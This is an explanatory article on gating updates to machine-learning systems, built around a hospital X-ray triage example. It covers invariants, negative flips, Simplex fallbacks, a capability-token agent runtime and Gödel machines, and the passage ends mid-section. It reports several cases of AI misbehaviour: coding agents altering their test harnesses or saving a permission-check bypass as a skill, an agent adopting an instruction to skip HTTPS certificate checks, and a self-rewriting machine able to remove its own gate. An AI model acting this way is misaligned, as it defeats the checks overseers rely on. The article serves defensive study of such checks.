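# Update gates for machine-learning systems: checking every change against preserved invariants

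## What an update gate is and which changes must pass through it

An update gate is a check that a proposed change to a machine-learning system must pass before it reaches the version people are using. The gate compares the changed version with the current one and allows the change only if there is evidence that certain chosen properties still hold. Software teams have long reviewed code and run automated tests before release. A gate for a machine-learning system must cover more, because much of what determines the system's behaviour is not code: learned weights (the numbers a model acquires in training), written instructions, stored notes, score cutoffs, and the data that testers use to judge all of these.

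As an example, a hypothetical hospital uses a triage classifier to flag X-rays that look urgent, so that a radiologist sees them first. The classifier has a sensitivity of 0.90, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 X-rays with an urgent finding. Its specificity is 0.85, so it wrongly flags 15 of every 100 X-rays without one. The hospital retrains the classifier every month on recent X-rays. It also runs a language-model assistant that answers questions from ward staff and follows a page of written rules. One rule forbids the assistant to describe an X-ray as clear before a radiologist has read it.

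### Terms

- An update is any lasting change to what determines the system's behaviour. A new line in the assistant's rules is an update; a correction that someone types into one conversation, and that vanishes with it, is not.
- The incumbent is the version now in use and the candidate is the version that would replace it. In March the February classifier is the incumbent and the newly trained one is the candidate.
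- The update gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a candidate before it takes effect. A very crude one accepts the March classifier if it scores higher than the February one.
- An invariant is a property that must hold before and after every accepted update, such as the rule about clear films.
- The false acceptance rate is the probability that the gate accepts a candidate it should reject. If 100 candidates fall below the hospital's floor for sensitivity and 5 get through, the rate is 0.05.
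- The true acceptance rate, which papers write as TPR, is the probability that the gate accepts a candidate it should accept. If 100 candidates deserve to pass and 60 do, the rate is 0.60.
- A sound gate never accepts a candidate that violates the stated property. Suppose the property is that the assistant has no permission to edit patient records. A gate that reads the permissions file and rejects any candidate with that permission is sound, provided the system enforces the file.

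Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, points out that a gate that rejects every update carries no risk but accomplishes nothing, so the two acceptance rates are meaningful only together. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which Ma and Wu sent one fixed stream of candidate updates for a pushing task through two gates. A gate with a very cautious confidence bound accepted none of them, while a gate with a paired statistical test accepted 31.6% at 2,000 trials per stage. In separate runs, adopting every update led to better learning than either gate did. This result is better read as showing how much learning is lost to gating than as a case against it, because a failed push does far less harm than a missed collapsed lung.

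Papers also report the share of accepted updates that are bad, which can be mistaken for the false acceptance rate. *BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) tested the crude gate above, which accepts any candidate with a better validation score. Across five collections of datasets, 12.5% to 25.6% of the accepted updates brought no gain, or a loss, on data held out from the start. Among accepted updates with an apparent gain of half a percentage point or less, the share was 38% to 64%. This share depends on the candidates proposed as well as on the gate. For example, a gate might have a false acceptance rate of 0.05 and a true acceptance rate of 0.60. If 80 of 100 candidates are good, it accepts 48 good ones and 1 bad one, so 2% of the accepted updates are bad. If only 20 are good, the same gate accepts 12 good ones and 4 bad ones, and the share is 25%.

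### Why one audit before release is not enough

An audit of a deployed system involves two claims, which *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) separates. The first is that the configuration the auditors tested had a given property, and the second is that the system now available under the same name is still that configuration. The audit supports the first claim. Any later change to weights, prompts, filters or serving software can make the second claim false, even if the name stays the same. In April 2025, an OpenAI training update made GPT-4o markedly more agreeable, and OpenAI reversed it within four days. The name did not change, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still applied.

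Ristea and Mavroudis also tried to use the supplier's own identifiers to determine which version was running. OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with some responses, which its documentation describes as identifying the configuration behind the answer. Over two months in 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints from six model names, keeping the prompt and settings constant. The most stable name, a dated snapshot, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the least stable returned 223. The field therefore can't be used to tie an audit to a version. The variation doesn't prove that the weights changed, because OpenAI does not publish exactly what the field means and the differences may come from hardware or serving software.

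Freezing a system permanently is impractical for many uses, even though it would keep the audit valid. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats continual retraining as a requirement wherever a system will encounter things its designers did not foresee, with fresh data for both training and verification. A frozen classifier also performs worse when the patient population changes, for instance when a hospital serving veterans or a rural district adopts a model from a university hospital. This would not trigger an update gate, because the model has not been updated, so the hospital also needs monitoring.

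### The routes by which behaviour changes

No one seems to have published a count of how often each kind of update is checked, so the verdicts below are judgements based on scattered cases and on how such work is normally organised.

- Retraining on newer data. Usually checked, since training ends in a validation score and somebody compares it with the old one. As Sunaryono's figures show, that comparison can be a poor check.
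- Fine-tuning, meaning further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. Usually checked on the task it was meant to improve, and less reliably on anything else. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, cite studies in which even benign fine-tuning weakened a model's earlier safety behaviour.
- Prompt and rule edits. These mostly get whatever review ordinary code gets, which probably does not include measuring behaviour. In the software repositories that *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) examined, 59.7% of the commits that changed a prompt were feature development and 18.9% were bug fixes. Rule files for coding agents change often too: of about 100 that *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) analysed, only 24 had never changed after the first commit, and 17 had between 16 and 20 commits. A larger study of 2,303 such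 files, which *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) cites, found the same pattern of frequent small additions.
- Memory and skill libraries, the notes and reusable procedures that an assistant saves for itself. Some research systems check these carefully. In *Living-Harness Is an Interactive-Agent Evolver* (2026), each new entry must rest on recorded evidence and may not override frozen policies. A plain memory feature in a product probably saves a note with no check at all.
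- Tool permissions. Usually checked as an access request (may this account write to that database?) and seldom as a change to what the model will do.
- Thresholds. The cutoff above which the classifier flags a film is one number in a settings file, and an engineer can often change it without rerunning any test.
- Input feature files, which list the inputs a model reads and how to compute them. At best these tend to get a format check. A file that is perfectly well formed can still swap two inputs.
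- A supplier's silent model swap. The customer does not check it, because the customer does not know about it.
- Edits to the tests: new test cases, corrected labels, a lower pass mark. Rarely checked, since people think of tests as the check. Gong and colleagues describe how a coding agent could learn to alter its test harness, after which the old tests no longer detect the behaviour they were there to catch.

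Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced model changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They queried 189 model endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and compared the probabilities that each model gave to its first word. They found 37 suspected changes at 7 providers. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to share details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software underneath it, so some of the 37 may not be model changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible changes, including fine-tuning, lower numerical precision, replacement by a smaller model trained to imitate the first, new system prompts and further reinforcement learning. Changing the prompt alone can do visible damage. Chauvin and colleagues note three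 occasions in 2025 when users of X met a Grok model with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

### Why a gate on weights leaves most routes open

Much of the theory of safe self-modification, including Scrivens's, concerns changes to a model's parameters. Of the nine routes above, only retraining and fine-tuning change the hospital's own weights. Suppose an engineer raises the classifier's cutoff to reduce false alarms. The weights stay the same, so a gate that checks only weights would miss the change, even though sensitivity might fall from 0.90 to 0.82.

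Systems built on language models widen the gap. *Argus* (2026) describes a research agent whose weights never change, while its stored memories, skills, test programs and routing decisions do. On a long run of coding tasks, the agent used 21% fewer input tokens and 15% less working time per task in later batches than in the first ones. These figures are observational, but they are consistent with a substantial change in behaviour while the weights stayed fixed.

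Changes of this sort can also do lasting harm. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on an agent that rewrites its own instructions. The experimenters planted benchmark tasks that used self-signed security certificates. The agent then added a standing instruction to skip HTTPS certificate checks, which confirm that a website is what it claims to be. Its successors inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A gate that checks only weights would have missed this change because it was a line of text in the agent's instructions.

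### The gate, step by step

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) expresses the decision to accept or reject an update as a formula. If *z* is the system's current state and *u* is a proposed update, the next state is Apply(*z*, *u*) when Gate(*u*) = 1. Otherwise, the system stays in state *z*.

1. Proposal. A person or program states what would change and why. Some proposals can stop here. In *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing* (2026), ordinary code decides which agents' prompts the system may edit at all; the agents that manage risk and review positions are off the list, and no added lesson may exceed 300 characters.

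2. Freezing and identification. The hospital copies everything that defines the candidate (weights, rules, cutoff, feature file, permissions) and computes a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if any part of the content does. All later evidence attaches to that hash. If someone fixes a typo in the rules afterwards, the result is a new candidate.

3. Classification. A reviewer or a program lists which parts differ from the incumbent and whether each difference is a tightening, which forbids more than before, or a loosening, which permits more. The self-improvement loop in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) can only tighten itself. This is also the point at which to ask whether the change alters the core interpretation, meaning what the system's goals, rules, labels and tests refer to. New weights trained on the same definition of "urgent" leave it alone.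 Dropping hairline fractures from the definition does not, even if every score goes up.

4. Evidence. For each invariant the gate needs either a mathematical proof or test results on data that neither trained nor selected the candidate. An average is not enough. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* recommends a case-by-case comparison beside the overall one, because a net gain can hide cases that the previous version got right. The March classifier might reach a sensitivity of 0.92 and still miss collapsed lungs that the February one caught.

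5. Decision. The gate accepts the candidate, rejects it, or escalates it. Missing evidence should count as a rejection. A change in the core interpretation goes to outside review, by people who neither propose the update nor can be overruled by the pipeline that produced it.

6. Record. The log keeps the hash, the evidence, the decision and the reasons, for rejected candidates as well as accepted ones. Without the rejected ones nobody can later work out whether the gate favours risky updates, as Gong and colleagues note.

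7. Release. Accepting a candidate and letting it run are separate acts, and the second needs a named person or body with the authority to do it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* adds a decision about scope, that is, which users or branches receive the update. The hospital might start with one ward, and it keeps the February version ready for a rollback.

8. Confirmation. Someone checks that the hash of the running system matches the hash in the log. On the hospital's own servers this is easy.

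Confirming that a model is unchanged is much harder when a supplier hosts it. Ristea and Mavroudis discuss two methods, attestation and behavioural fingerprinting. In attestation, secure hardware at the supplier signs a report of exactly what is loaded. This is strong evidence, but it needs the supplier's cooperation and equipment that is not yet in place at commercial scale. In behavioural fingerprinting, the customer sends test questions and compares the answers with earlier ones. This needs no permission, but it gives only a probability, and a supplier who can recognise the questions can defeat it. Chauvin and colleagues put the cost of probing one endpoint hourly at about $0.14 a year. Any such probe detects a swap only after it has taken effect, so the customer cannot gate changes to a hosted model unless the contract requires the supplier to announce them in advance.

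### Four controls around the gate

A gate can follow all of these steps and still fail if the system under test can access the tests, or if nobody can undo a mistake. Gong and colleagues set out four controls for systems that keep changing. They offer these as principles, without a tested success rate, and say their effectiveness depends on the threat and on whether the boundaries can be enforced.

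Modification boundaries specify which components a system may change and who may authorise a change to that list. A coding agent might be allowed to propose new skills but not to edit security tests or widen its own permissions. The boundary also covers information, so text from an untrusted source should not become a permanent memory just because the assistant read it.

Gating before commitment keeps the candidate separate from the live system until it has been assessed, for example by running it on a copy of the incoming films while the live system still makes the decisions. The assessment must include the components that will use the candidate's output, since a change that is safe on its own may be unsafe in combination with them. Gong and colleagues insist that passing the gate provides evidence for a decision but does not authorise deployment.

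Independent verification and authorisation prevent the component that proposes an update from also approving it. *Argus* is a borderline case. It normally admits new memories and skills only after another role reviews them, but for certain low-risk tasks the component that did the work may review itself. This saves effort, but it also makes deciding which tasks are low-risk part of the gate. Adding a second reviewer doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught if both reviewers have the same blind spots. If an update would alter the tests or the gate, Gong and colleagues want approval from an authority that the update cannot change or replace.

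Traceability and recovery require linking each accepted update to its source, evidence, verifier and everything later built on it. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that finds a way around a permission check, earns a high score with it and saves it as a reusable skill. Deleting the skill does not fix the workflows that already copied it, or a model trained on those workflows. Recovery means finding these descendants, quarantining or retesting them, and then watching for the fault to return as the system keeps adapting. Rollback cannot undo some effects. The hospital can restore the February classifier in minutes, but it cannot undo the hours a patient spent waiting because they were wrongly placed in the queue.

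## Writing invariants that a machine can check

A gate can use an invariant only if a program can decide, or at least estimate, whether it holds. The hospital's rule that the assistant must not describe an X-ray as clear before a radiologist has read it must first be turned into something a program can check, and there are several ways to do that. A program could confirm that the rule is still on the assistant's page of rules, which is easy but is weak evidence of how the assistant will behave. Testers could ask the assistant 500 questions about unread X-rays and count the answers that call one clear. If they find none, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%, at least for questions like those. Or the surrounding software could switch the assistant off for any patient whose latest X-ray has no radiologist's report. This gives by far the strongest guarantee, but it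 also blocks harmless questions about the same patient.

### Five kinds of invariant

It helps to sort invariants by what can establish them.

| Kind | An example from the hospital | What can establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural rule | The classifier may reorder the reading queue but never remove an X-ray from it | Ordinary code that compares the queue before and after |
| Property over a region of inputs | For each X-ray in a reference set, no change of up to 2% in pixel brightness turns a flag off | A mathematical proof that covers every such change |
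| Statistical floor | Sensitivity is at least 0.88 | Enough labelled X-rays that played no part in training |
| Case-by-case non-regression | The candidate flags all 200 collapsed lungs on a protected list that the incumbent flags | Running both versions on the same X-rays |
| Process rule | Nobody who trained the candidate may change the test labels | Access logs and signatures |

An easy mistake is to write an invariant that the available evidence can't support. A program can't confirm "The classifier must never miss a collapsed lung" by inspecting a file, as it could with a structural rule, and no test set can show that the classifier will never miss one. The hospital has to replace this invariant with a minimum sensitivity for collapsed lungs, a protected list of cases, or both.

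The brightness rule has a similar problem. Testers could try a thousand alterations of each X-ray and still leave almost all possible ones untried, so a full guarantee needs a proof about the weights. An update can also break the rule without visibly lowering accuracy. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes regressions in robustness as well as in accuracy. The new model may lose the old one's resistance to small alterations of an input.

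A statistical floor applies to the candidate alone, while a non-inferiority margin limits how much worse the candidate may be than the incumbent. Neither identifies the patients for whom the candidate does worse.

Process rules apply to how an update is proposed and reviewed, not to the model itself. They are on the list because the other kinds of evidence can't be trusted if the person proposing the update can change that evidence. A machine can check that a reviewer signed, but not that the reviewer read the document first.

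### Negative flips

*Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong.

Suppose the hospital runs the February and March classifiers on the same 1,000 X-rays, all of which show an urgent finding, so accuracy equals sensitivity. Accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, but 3% of the cases flip from right to wrong.

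| | March right | March wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| February right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| February wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The March classifier repairs 50 cases and breaks 30, for a net gain of 20. Those 30 negative flips make up 37.5% of its 80 misses. The two accuracy figures alone would allow any number of negative flips from 0 to 80. If the two classifiers made their mistakes independently, the expected number would be 0.90 × 0.08 × 1,000 = 72.

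Papers calculate the flip rate in two ways. Yan and colleagues divide the number of flips by all cases, which gives 3% here. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the cases that the old model got right, which gives 30/900, or 3.3%. The difference grows when the old model is less accurate. If February's accuracy had been 40%, the same 30 flips would be 3% by the first definition and 7.5% by the second, so the invariant has to specify the denominator.

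#### Where the idea came from

In ordinary software, an update is backward compatible if older programs still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies the term to classifiers. In its example, a doctor uses a system that predicts hospital readmissions with 95% accuracy, and she learns over a year that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this, so she may make worse decisions about them.

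In a test of this idea, paid online workers played 150 rounds of a game in which an AI judged whether objects were defective. Accepting a correct judgement earned $0.04 and accepting a wrong one cost $0.16. Workers could also get the right answer themselves, at an opportunity cost. Halfway through, an update raised the AI's accuracy from 80% to 85%. When the update introduced new kinds of error, teams of workers and AI scored lower than teams whose AI had not improved, because the workers had to relearn when to trust it. The mechanism plausibly carries over to a radiology department, since radiologists will also form habits about which unflagged X-rays can wait. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, because the game used invented objects and a deliberately harsh penalty.

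Other software can depend on old behaviour in the same way. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a finance team that keeps a blacklist of spoofed company names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros for the letter o. A better text reader that confuses zeros with letters would let receipts with those names through. The paper proposes two scores: the share of the old model's successes that the new one keeps, and the share of the new model's errors that the old one also made. For the March classifier these are 870/900 (96.7%) and 50/80 (62.5%).

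#### How common flips are

Flips occur even when a model is retrained on the same data. Srivastava and colleagues trained a simple credit-risk model twice on identical data, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. On average, the second model was right on only 94.5% of the cases the first got right. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they disagreed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. For language tasks with structured outputs such as parse trees, *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports negative flip rates of at least 1.55% from small changes such as a new seed. The hospital should therefore retrain the February classifier on February's data a few times before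 it picks a limit, to see how many flips come from chance alone.

Updates that bring only a small improvement can also break cases the old model got right. *MUSCLE* (2024), which examined updates to language models, found more of these negative flips where the overall gain was smaller.

In *RAGFlip*, Irankhah and Arif (2026) replaced BM25, a keyword-matching method for fetching the documents a language model answers from, with three neural retrievers and compared them on three collections of questions. Every replacement did better overall. When only the top result counted, though, the replacements lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of the questions that BM25 had served correctly. The flip rate depended heavily on the definition of success. On one collection, with ten results per question, it was 1.9% to 2.4% if finding any relevant passage counted as a success, and 12.3% to 17.3% if the retriever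 had to find every relevant passage.

The rate also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that grade search results. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini caused regressions in 28.0% of cases with one grading prompt and 11.5% with another. A hospital that measures flips on a supplier's test prompts may therefore learn little about its own assistant.

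#### Turning flips into an invariant

Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, treat updating as improving the model subject to a limit on negative flips. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) summarises this limit as either zero or a small constant.

A limit of zero flips across all 1,000 X-rays would reject nearly every retraining, because changing the random seed alone flips some predictions. A zero limit makes more sense for a short protected list, such as the 200 collapsed lungs, where even one newly missed case is serious and experts have checked the labels. A wrong label can make a correction look like a flip. For the other X-rays, the hospital might set a limit of 2%.

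The March classifier would break that limit, but rejecting it would mean 20 more missed findings per 1,000 urgent X-rays. The main difficulty with non-regression rules is that they give patients whom the incumbent served well a protection that other patients don't get. This can be justified because flips disrupt staff habits and may all fall on one group or one dangerous condition. Neither is certain in a given case, so breaking the limit should probably trigger a human review of the 30 X-rays rather than automatic rejection, which fits the protected list better.

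Training can also reduce flips. Yan and colleagues trained new models to imitate the old one, with extra weight on cases the old one had got right. In one comparison, this cut the flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the new model's error rate rose only from 30.29% to 30.47%. Running both versions is less dependable. Sheng and Lu looked for warning signs, such as the new model's low confidence, that could be used to identify risky requests and send them back to the old model. No single sign worked across tasks and updates. When they rerouted the riskiest 10% of requests, they reported a clear net gain in only one of the three cases they discuss, because rerouting also loses answers that only the new model gets right.

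### Enforcing an invariant outside the learned part

Every retraining invalidates the existing evidence about the classifier's own behaviour. If ordinary software around the classifier enforces a property, the evidence for that property remains valid after retraining, as long as nobody changes that software. Control engineers developed a version of this approach in the 1990s for much the same purpose.

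*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated controllers because a failed upgrade could halt production. In one anecdote, a line manager refuses an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last code change took the whole process down. The usual protection was to run identical copies of the software and follow the majority. This creates what the paper calls the upgrade paradox. Upgrading a minority of the copies has no effect, but upgrading a majority makes the system fail if the upgrade contains a bug.

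Their alternative, the Simplex architecture, runs two different controllers. One is new and complex, and nobody has verified it. The other is simple and engineers have verified that it is safe. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Engineers divide the states of the machine into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states in between. The safety specification is a logical condition that excludes every mishap state.
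2. The complex controller normally runs the machine.
3. A monitor watches the machine's state. It looks for signs that the machine is nearing the point from which the simple controller could no longer bring it back.
4. Before the machine reaches that point, a switch hands control to the simple controller.

The two controllers can issue different commands as long as both satisfy the specification, so engineers can replace the complex one while the plant is running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated this on a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998), and *S3A* (2012) lists pacemakers and advanced avionics among later uses. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), verification has to focus on the fallback controller, the monitor and the decision logic.

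Later work relaxed some of these conditions. In the traditional design, the fallback keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains a neural network during operation and returns control to it. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the fallback, so the fallback can also be a neural network.

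Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, put a neural controller in one isolated part of a chip and the sensors, motors, monitor and fallback in another, so that an attack on the first part can't easily reach the second. They tried this on a balancing pendulum and a small rover. For the pendulum, they could calculate the region from which the fallback was certain to regain balance. A rover among obstacles is too complicated for that calculation, so they used limits on speed and distance instead. They warn that repeatedly switching between two controllers can make a system unstable.

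*GURU* (2026) applies the pattern to a hierarchy of learned agents for engineering work. For each agent, a rules engine selects either the agent or a validated conventional program.

The hospital can borrow part of this. The software that manages the reading queue could move any X-ray to the front after 60 minutes unread, whatever the classifier's score. If enough radiologists are on duty, this and the rule that no X-ray may leave the queue limit how long a missed finding can wait, and no update to the classifier can remove that limit.

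However, it cannot enforce sensitivity. A monitor can detect that a pendulum is starting to fall, but the queue software cannot distinguish an unflagged X-ray with a collapsed lung from one without. The February classifier is also not a proper fallback in the Simplex sense. It is as complex as the March one and learned from much of the same data, so the two may well miss the same cases. *GURU* notes a similar concern in nuclear plants, where the main worry is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs.

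### One permitted path to action

*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, which Deepak Soni published in July 2026, applies the same separation to AI agents. It describes Soni's own runtime, Antahkarana, the software that runs the agents and connects them to tools. A language model may propose any action, but the components that carry out actions accept only a capability token, which is a signed, single-use permission for one specific action. Only a component called the control ring can issue tokens, so a new model gains no new way to act. The control ring reads a risk score that a separate component has given the proposed action, and it issues a token only if its verdict is "allow".

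The runtime has six standing invariants. All actions go through one path. The system may tighten its own policy, but only a person may loosen it. The runtime logs every decision, including human ones. The control software works with hashes of content instead of the content. An unused feature adds no overhead. Acceptance tests for each new capability come before its code. People can use the word "invariant" loosely, and here the rules about hashes and unused features are closer to engineering preferences than to safety properties.

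#### Tests before the feature

Writing the tests first prevents anyone from fitting them to what the feature turned out to do. Each set checks a claim that a measurement could disprove, and the accumulated suite runs again on every change. Soni built the runtime through six such gates in a fixed order. They covered reconstructing past decisions from logs, resisting malicious instructions, learning from feedback without becoming more permissive, halting any agent in a fleet at once, isolating customers from one another, and letting the system propose changes to its own policy. At the gate for malicious instructions, the runtime blocked all 432 attacks in a test with a 7-billion-parameter model. If new attacks resembled those 432, their true success rate would be below about 0.7%, with 95% confidence.

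#### Checking the checker

The evidence for the single path to action is stronger than a test would provide. Soni wrote a small model of the coordination logic (time steps, verdicts, tokens, actions and a supervisor's stop command) and a program that visits all 291 states the model can reach. In all of them, no action occurs without a valid token, no agent acts after the time step in which a stop command arrives, and no token works twice.

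A checker that reports "safe" every time might be broken, so Soni also gives it three deliberately faulty models, and the test suite fails unless it catches all three. The checker found a way around the control ring in 4 steps, an action after a stop command in 8, and a reused token in 5. The search method guarantees that these are the shortest routes to each failure. This kind of test takes little effort and works for any gate. The hospital could keep a classifier sabotaged to ignore collapsed lungs and submit it every month. If the gate ever accepted it, the hospital would know that the gate had stopped working.

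The model could also drift away from the real code. To catch this, the build replays execution traces (step-by-step records of what the runtime did) through the model and fails if the model rejects one. The model accepted one million legal traces and rejected a hand-made trace that bypassed the ring. The million traces were synthetic, so they are weaker evidence about behaviour in real use.

#### Automatic tightening

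When the system proposes a change to its own policy, the proposal can contain only changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a blocked category, and not edits to the tests or the verifier. A program determines from the rules whether the change tightens or loosens the policy, and ignores any label from the proposer. A change that tightens the policy can take effect automatically if it passes the tests, but one that loosens it always needs a person's approval. The proposal must also include a prediction of its effects, and the pipeline closes the proposal if the measured effects differ. In the demonstration, the system lowered its threshold for notifying someone from a risk score of 0.80 to 0.59, and the change took effect without human approval.

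The asymmetry is sensible where refusing does little harm. It works less well for the hospital's X-ray classifier. Lowering the cutoff flags more X-rays, which is stricter about missed findings but more permissive about false alarms, so someone has to decide in advance which direction counts as tighter. A long series of automatic tightenings could also end with every X-ray marked urgent, which would make the classifier useless. A floor on specificity would prevent that.

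#### Six later releases

Soni then extended the runtime through six more releases and reran the checks at each one.

| Release | New invariants | States checked | Broken models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model serving, cited retrieval and overnight memory consolidation | 0 | none new | none new |
| Memory with provable forgetting | 4 | 273 | 4 |
| An agent that plans and calls tools | 5 | 273 | 5 |
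| Abstaining when unsure, and tamper-evident records | 6 | sampled inputs only | 6 |
| Many sub-agents working at once | 5 | 148 | 15 |
| Self-improvement, and keeping its results in-house | 6 | 72 and 8 | 7 |

One new invariant requires that forgetting a fact also delete everything derived from it. Another requires a self-improvement to show a strict gain in externally verified correctness, and a rise in the model's own confidence does not count. In one run on real hardware, the self-improvement gate let a small model go from 20% to 70% accuracy on held-out questions. It rejected one candidate that had only become more confident and another that had become less accurate. The suite grew from 122 tests to 563, and Soni reports that the original action-safety invariants held throughout without modification.

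#### How much this establishes

Soni, the paper's only author, also wrote the runtime, the invariants, the faulty models and the tests, and acknowledges that the results are self-graded. A public attack challenge and a long production trial were planned but not complete at publication.

The proofs cover small models of the coordination logic, and Soni doesn't claim to have proved anything about larger ones. The paper lists six numbered invariants for the core, but its account of the 291-state check names only three of them. The proof also doesn't cover the component that scores how risky an action is. This is an important omission because if the scorer rated every action as harmless, every action would have a valid token and the central invariant would still hold.

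The six releases are encouraging but weaker evidence than they look, because the same person designed the core and chose the features, and may have favoured features that fitted it. The paper also describes no release that the gate stopped. It does support the narrower but useful conclusion that one developer could keep a machine-checked rule about permissions in place while the software around it grew considerably.

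### Does an incomplete list give false assurance?

The main objection to invariants is that people can only write them for failures they have thought of. Suppose the March classifier passes every check on the hospital's list but does badly on X-rays from a new portable machine. Because the log shows only passes, staff may trust the update more than they would trust an unchecked one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) accepts that open environments and shifting data, among other things, leave a "residual assurance gap" that no amount of design, testing and verification before deployment will close.

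It proposes restricting what the learned component is allowed to do, as Simplex does, instead of trying to list everything the component might do wrong. A list of permitted actions blocks by default the unforeseen actions that a list of forbidden ones would let through. This works for the assistant, which should never edit records. It doesn't help with the portable machine, because the classifier is permitted to rank X-rays and the harm comes from ranking them badly.

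Case-by-case non-regression covers some of that gap. A lost case shows up in the comparison even if nobody has named "portable machines" as a category, as long as the test set includes such X-rays and the incumbent got them right. Xie and colleagues also used behavioural tests to find which kinds of language the regressions fell on. The weakness is that the comparison misses failures the incumbent shares. If the February model also did badly on portable X-rays, it had few correct answers there for an update to lose.

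The hospital can also add an invariant after every incident, together with a broken candidate that the new check must catch. The list improves over time, but each addition comes only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. Longer lists also reject more good updates by chance. With 20 independent checks that each wrongly fail a good candidate 2% of the time, about a third of good candidates fail at least one. Some losses also don't show up in any list of outcomes. For example, if an update removes one of two overlapping safeguards, nothing goes wrong until the other fails.

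The objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof that the system is safe, and even a full set of passes is only moderate grounds for accepting an update. It is a much weaker reason to have no invariants, because a failed check is still strong grounds for rejection. A candidate that starts deleting X-rays from the queue should be rejected however incomplete the list is. Next to each acceptance, the hospital could record the machines, patient groups and findings that no invariant covers, as a reminder of the limits of a pass.

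## Proving that a weight update preserves a property

A very strict update gate would accept an update only after proving mathematically that it is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine around this idea in *Gödel Machines*, a technical report first issued in 2003. No practical system works this way. Less ambitious methods can prove that an update preserves one chosen property, though so far only for small networks or small parts of large ones.

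### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, which tries possible proofs one after another. According to Schmidhuber's survey *2006* (2007), its designers must also supply axioms, statements that proofs may take for granted, describing the hardware, the machine's starting code and whatever the designers know about its environment. They also supply a utility function, a formula for how well the machine is doing. The searcher looks for a program that would rewrite part of the machine, together with a proof that the rewrite would increase utility. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite.

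The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for an alternative, as *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) explains. This prevents the machine from taking a small improvement when its axioms imply that it should wait for a larger one. A rewrite can change any part of the code, including the proof searcher, so the machine may remove its own update gate if it can prove that this raises utility.

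The first obstacle to building one is writing the axioms. For the hospital's triage classifier, they would have to describe how diseases appear on X-rays, how the patient population will change and how radiologists respond to flags. The hospital's data on these things support estimates but not proofs. The hospital would also need a utility function that weighs a missed collapsed lung against a longer queue. If the axioms or the utility function is wrong, a rewrite can be harmful even when its proof is valid.

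The search would also take too long. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, note that deciding whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output is NP-complete for common types of network. Every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. Proving something about all the future consequences of a rewrite would be far harder.

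Finally, a Gödel machine rejects every useful change whose usefulness it can't prove. *Simple Algorithmic Principles* argues that if no provably useful rewrite exists, humans won't find one either. That may be true of provable improvements, but the hospital can benefit from a retrained classifier without any proof. A Gödel machine in charge of the classifier would probably never replace the February version.

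### Changing the proof along with the model

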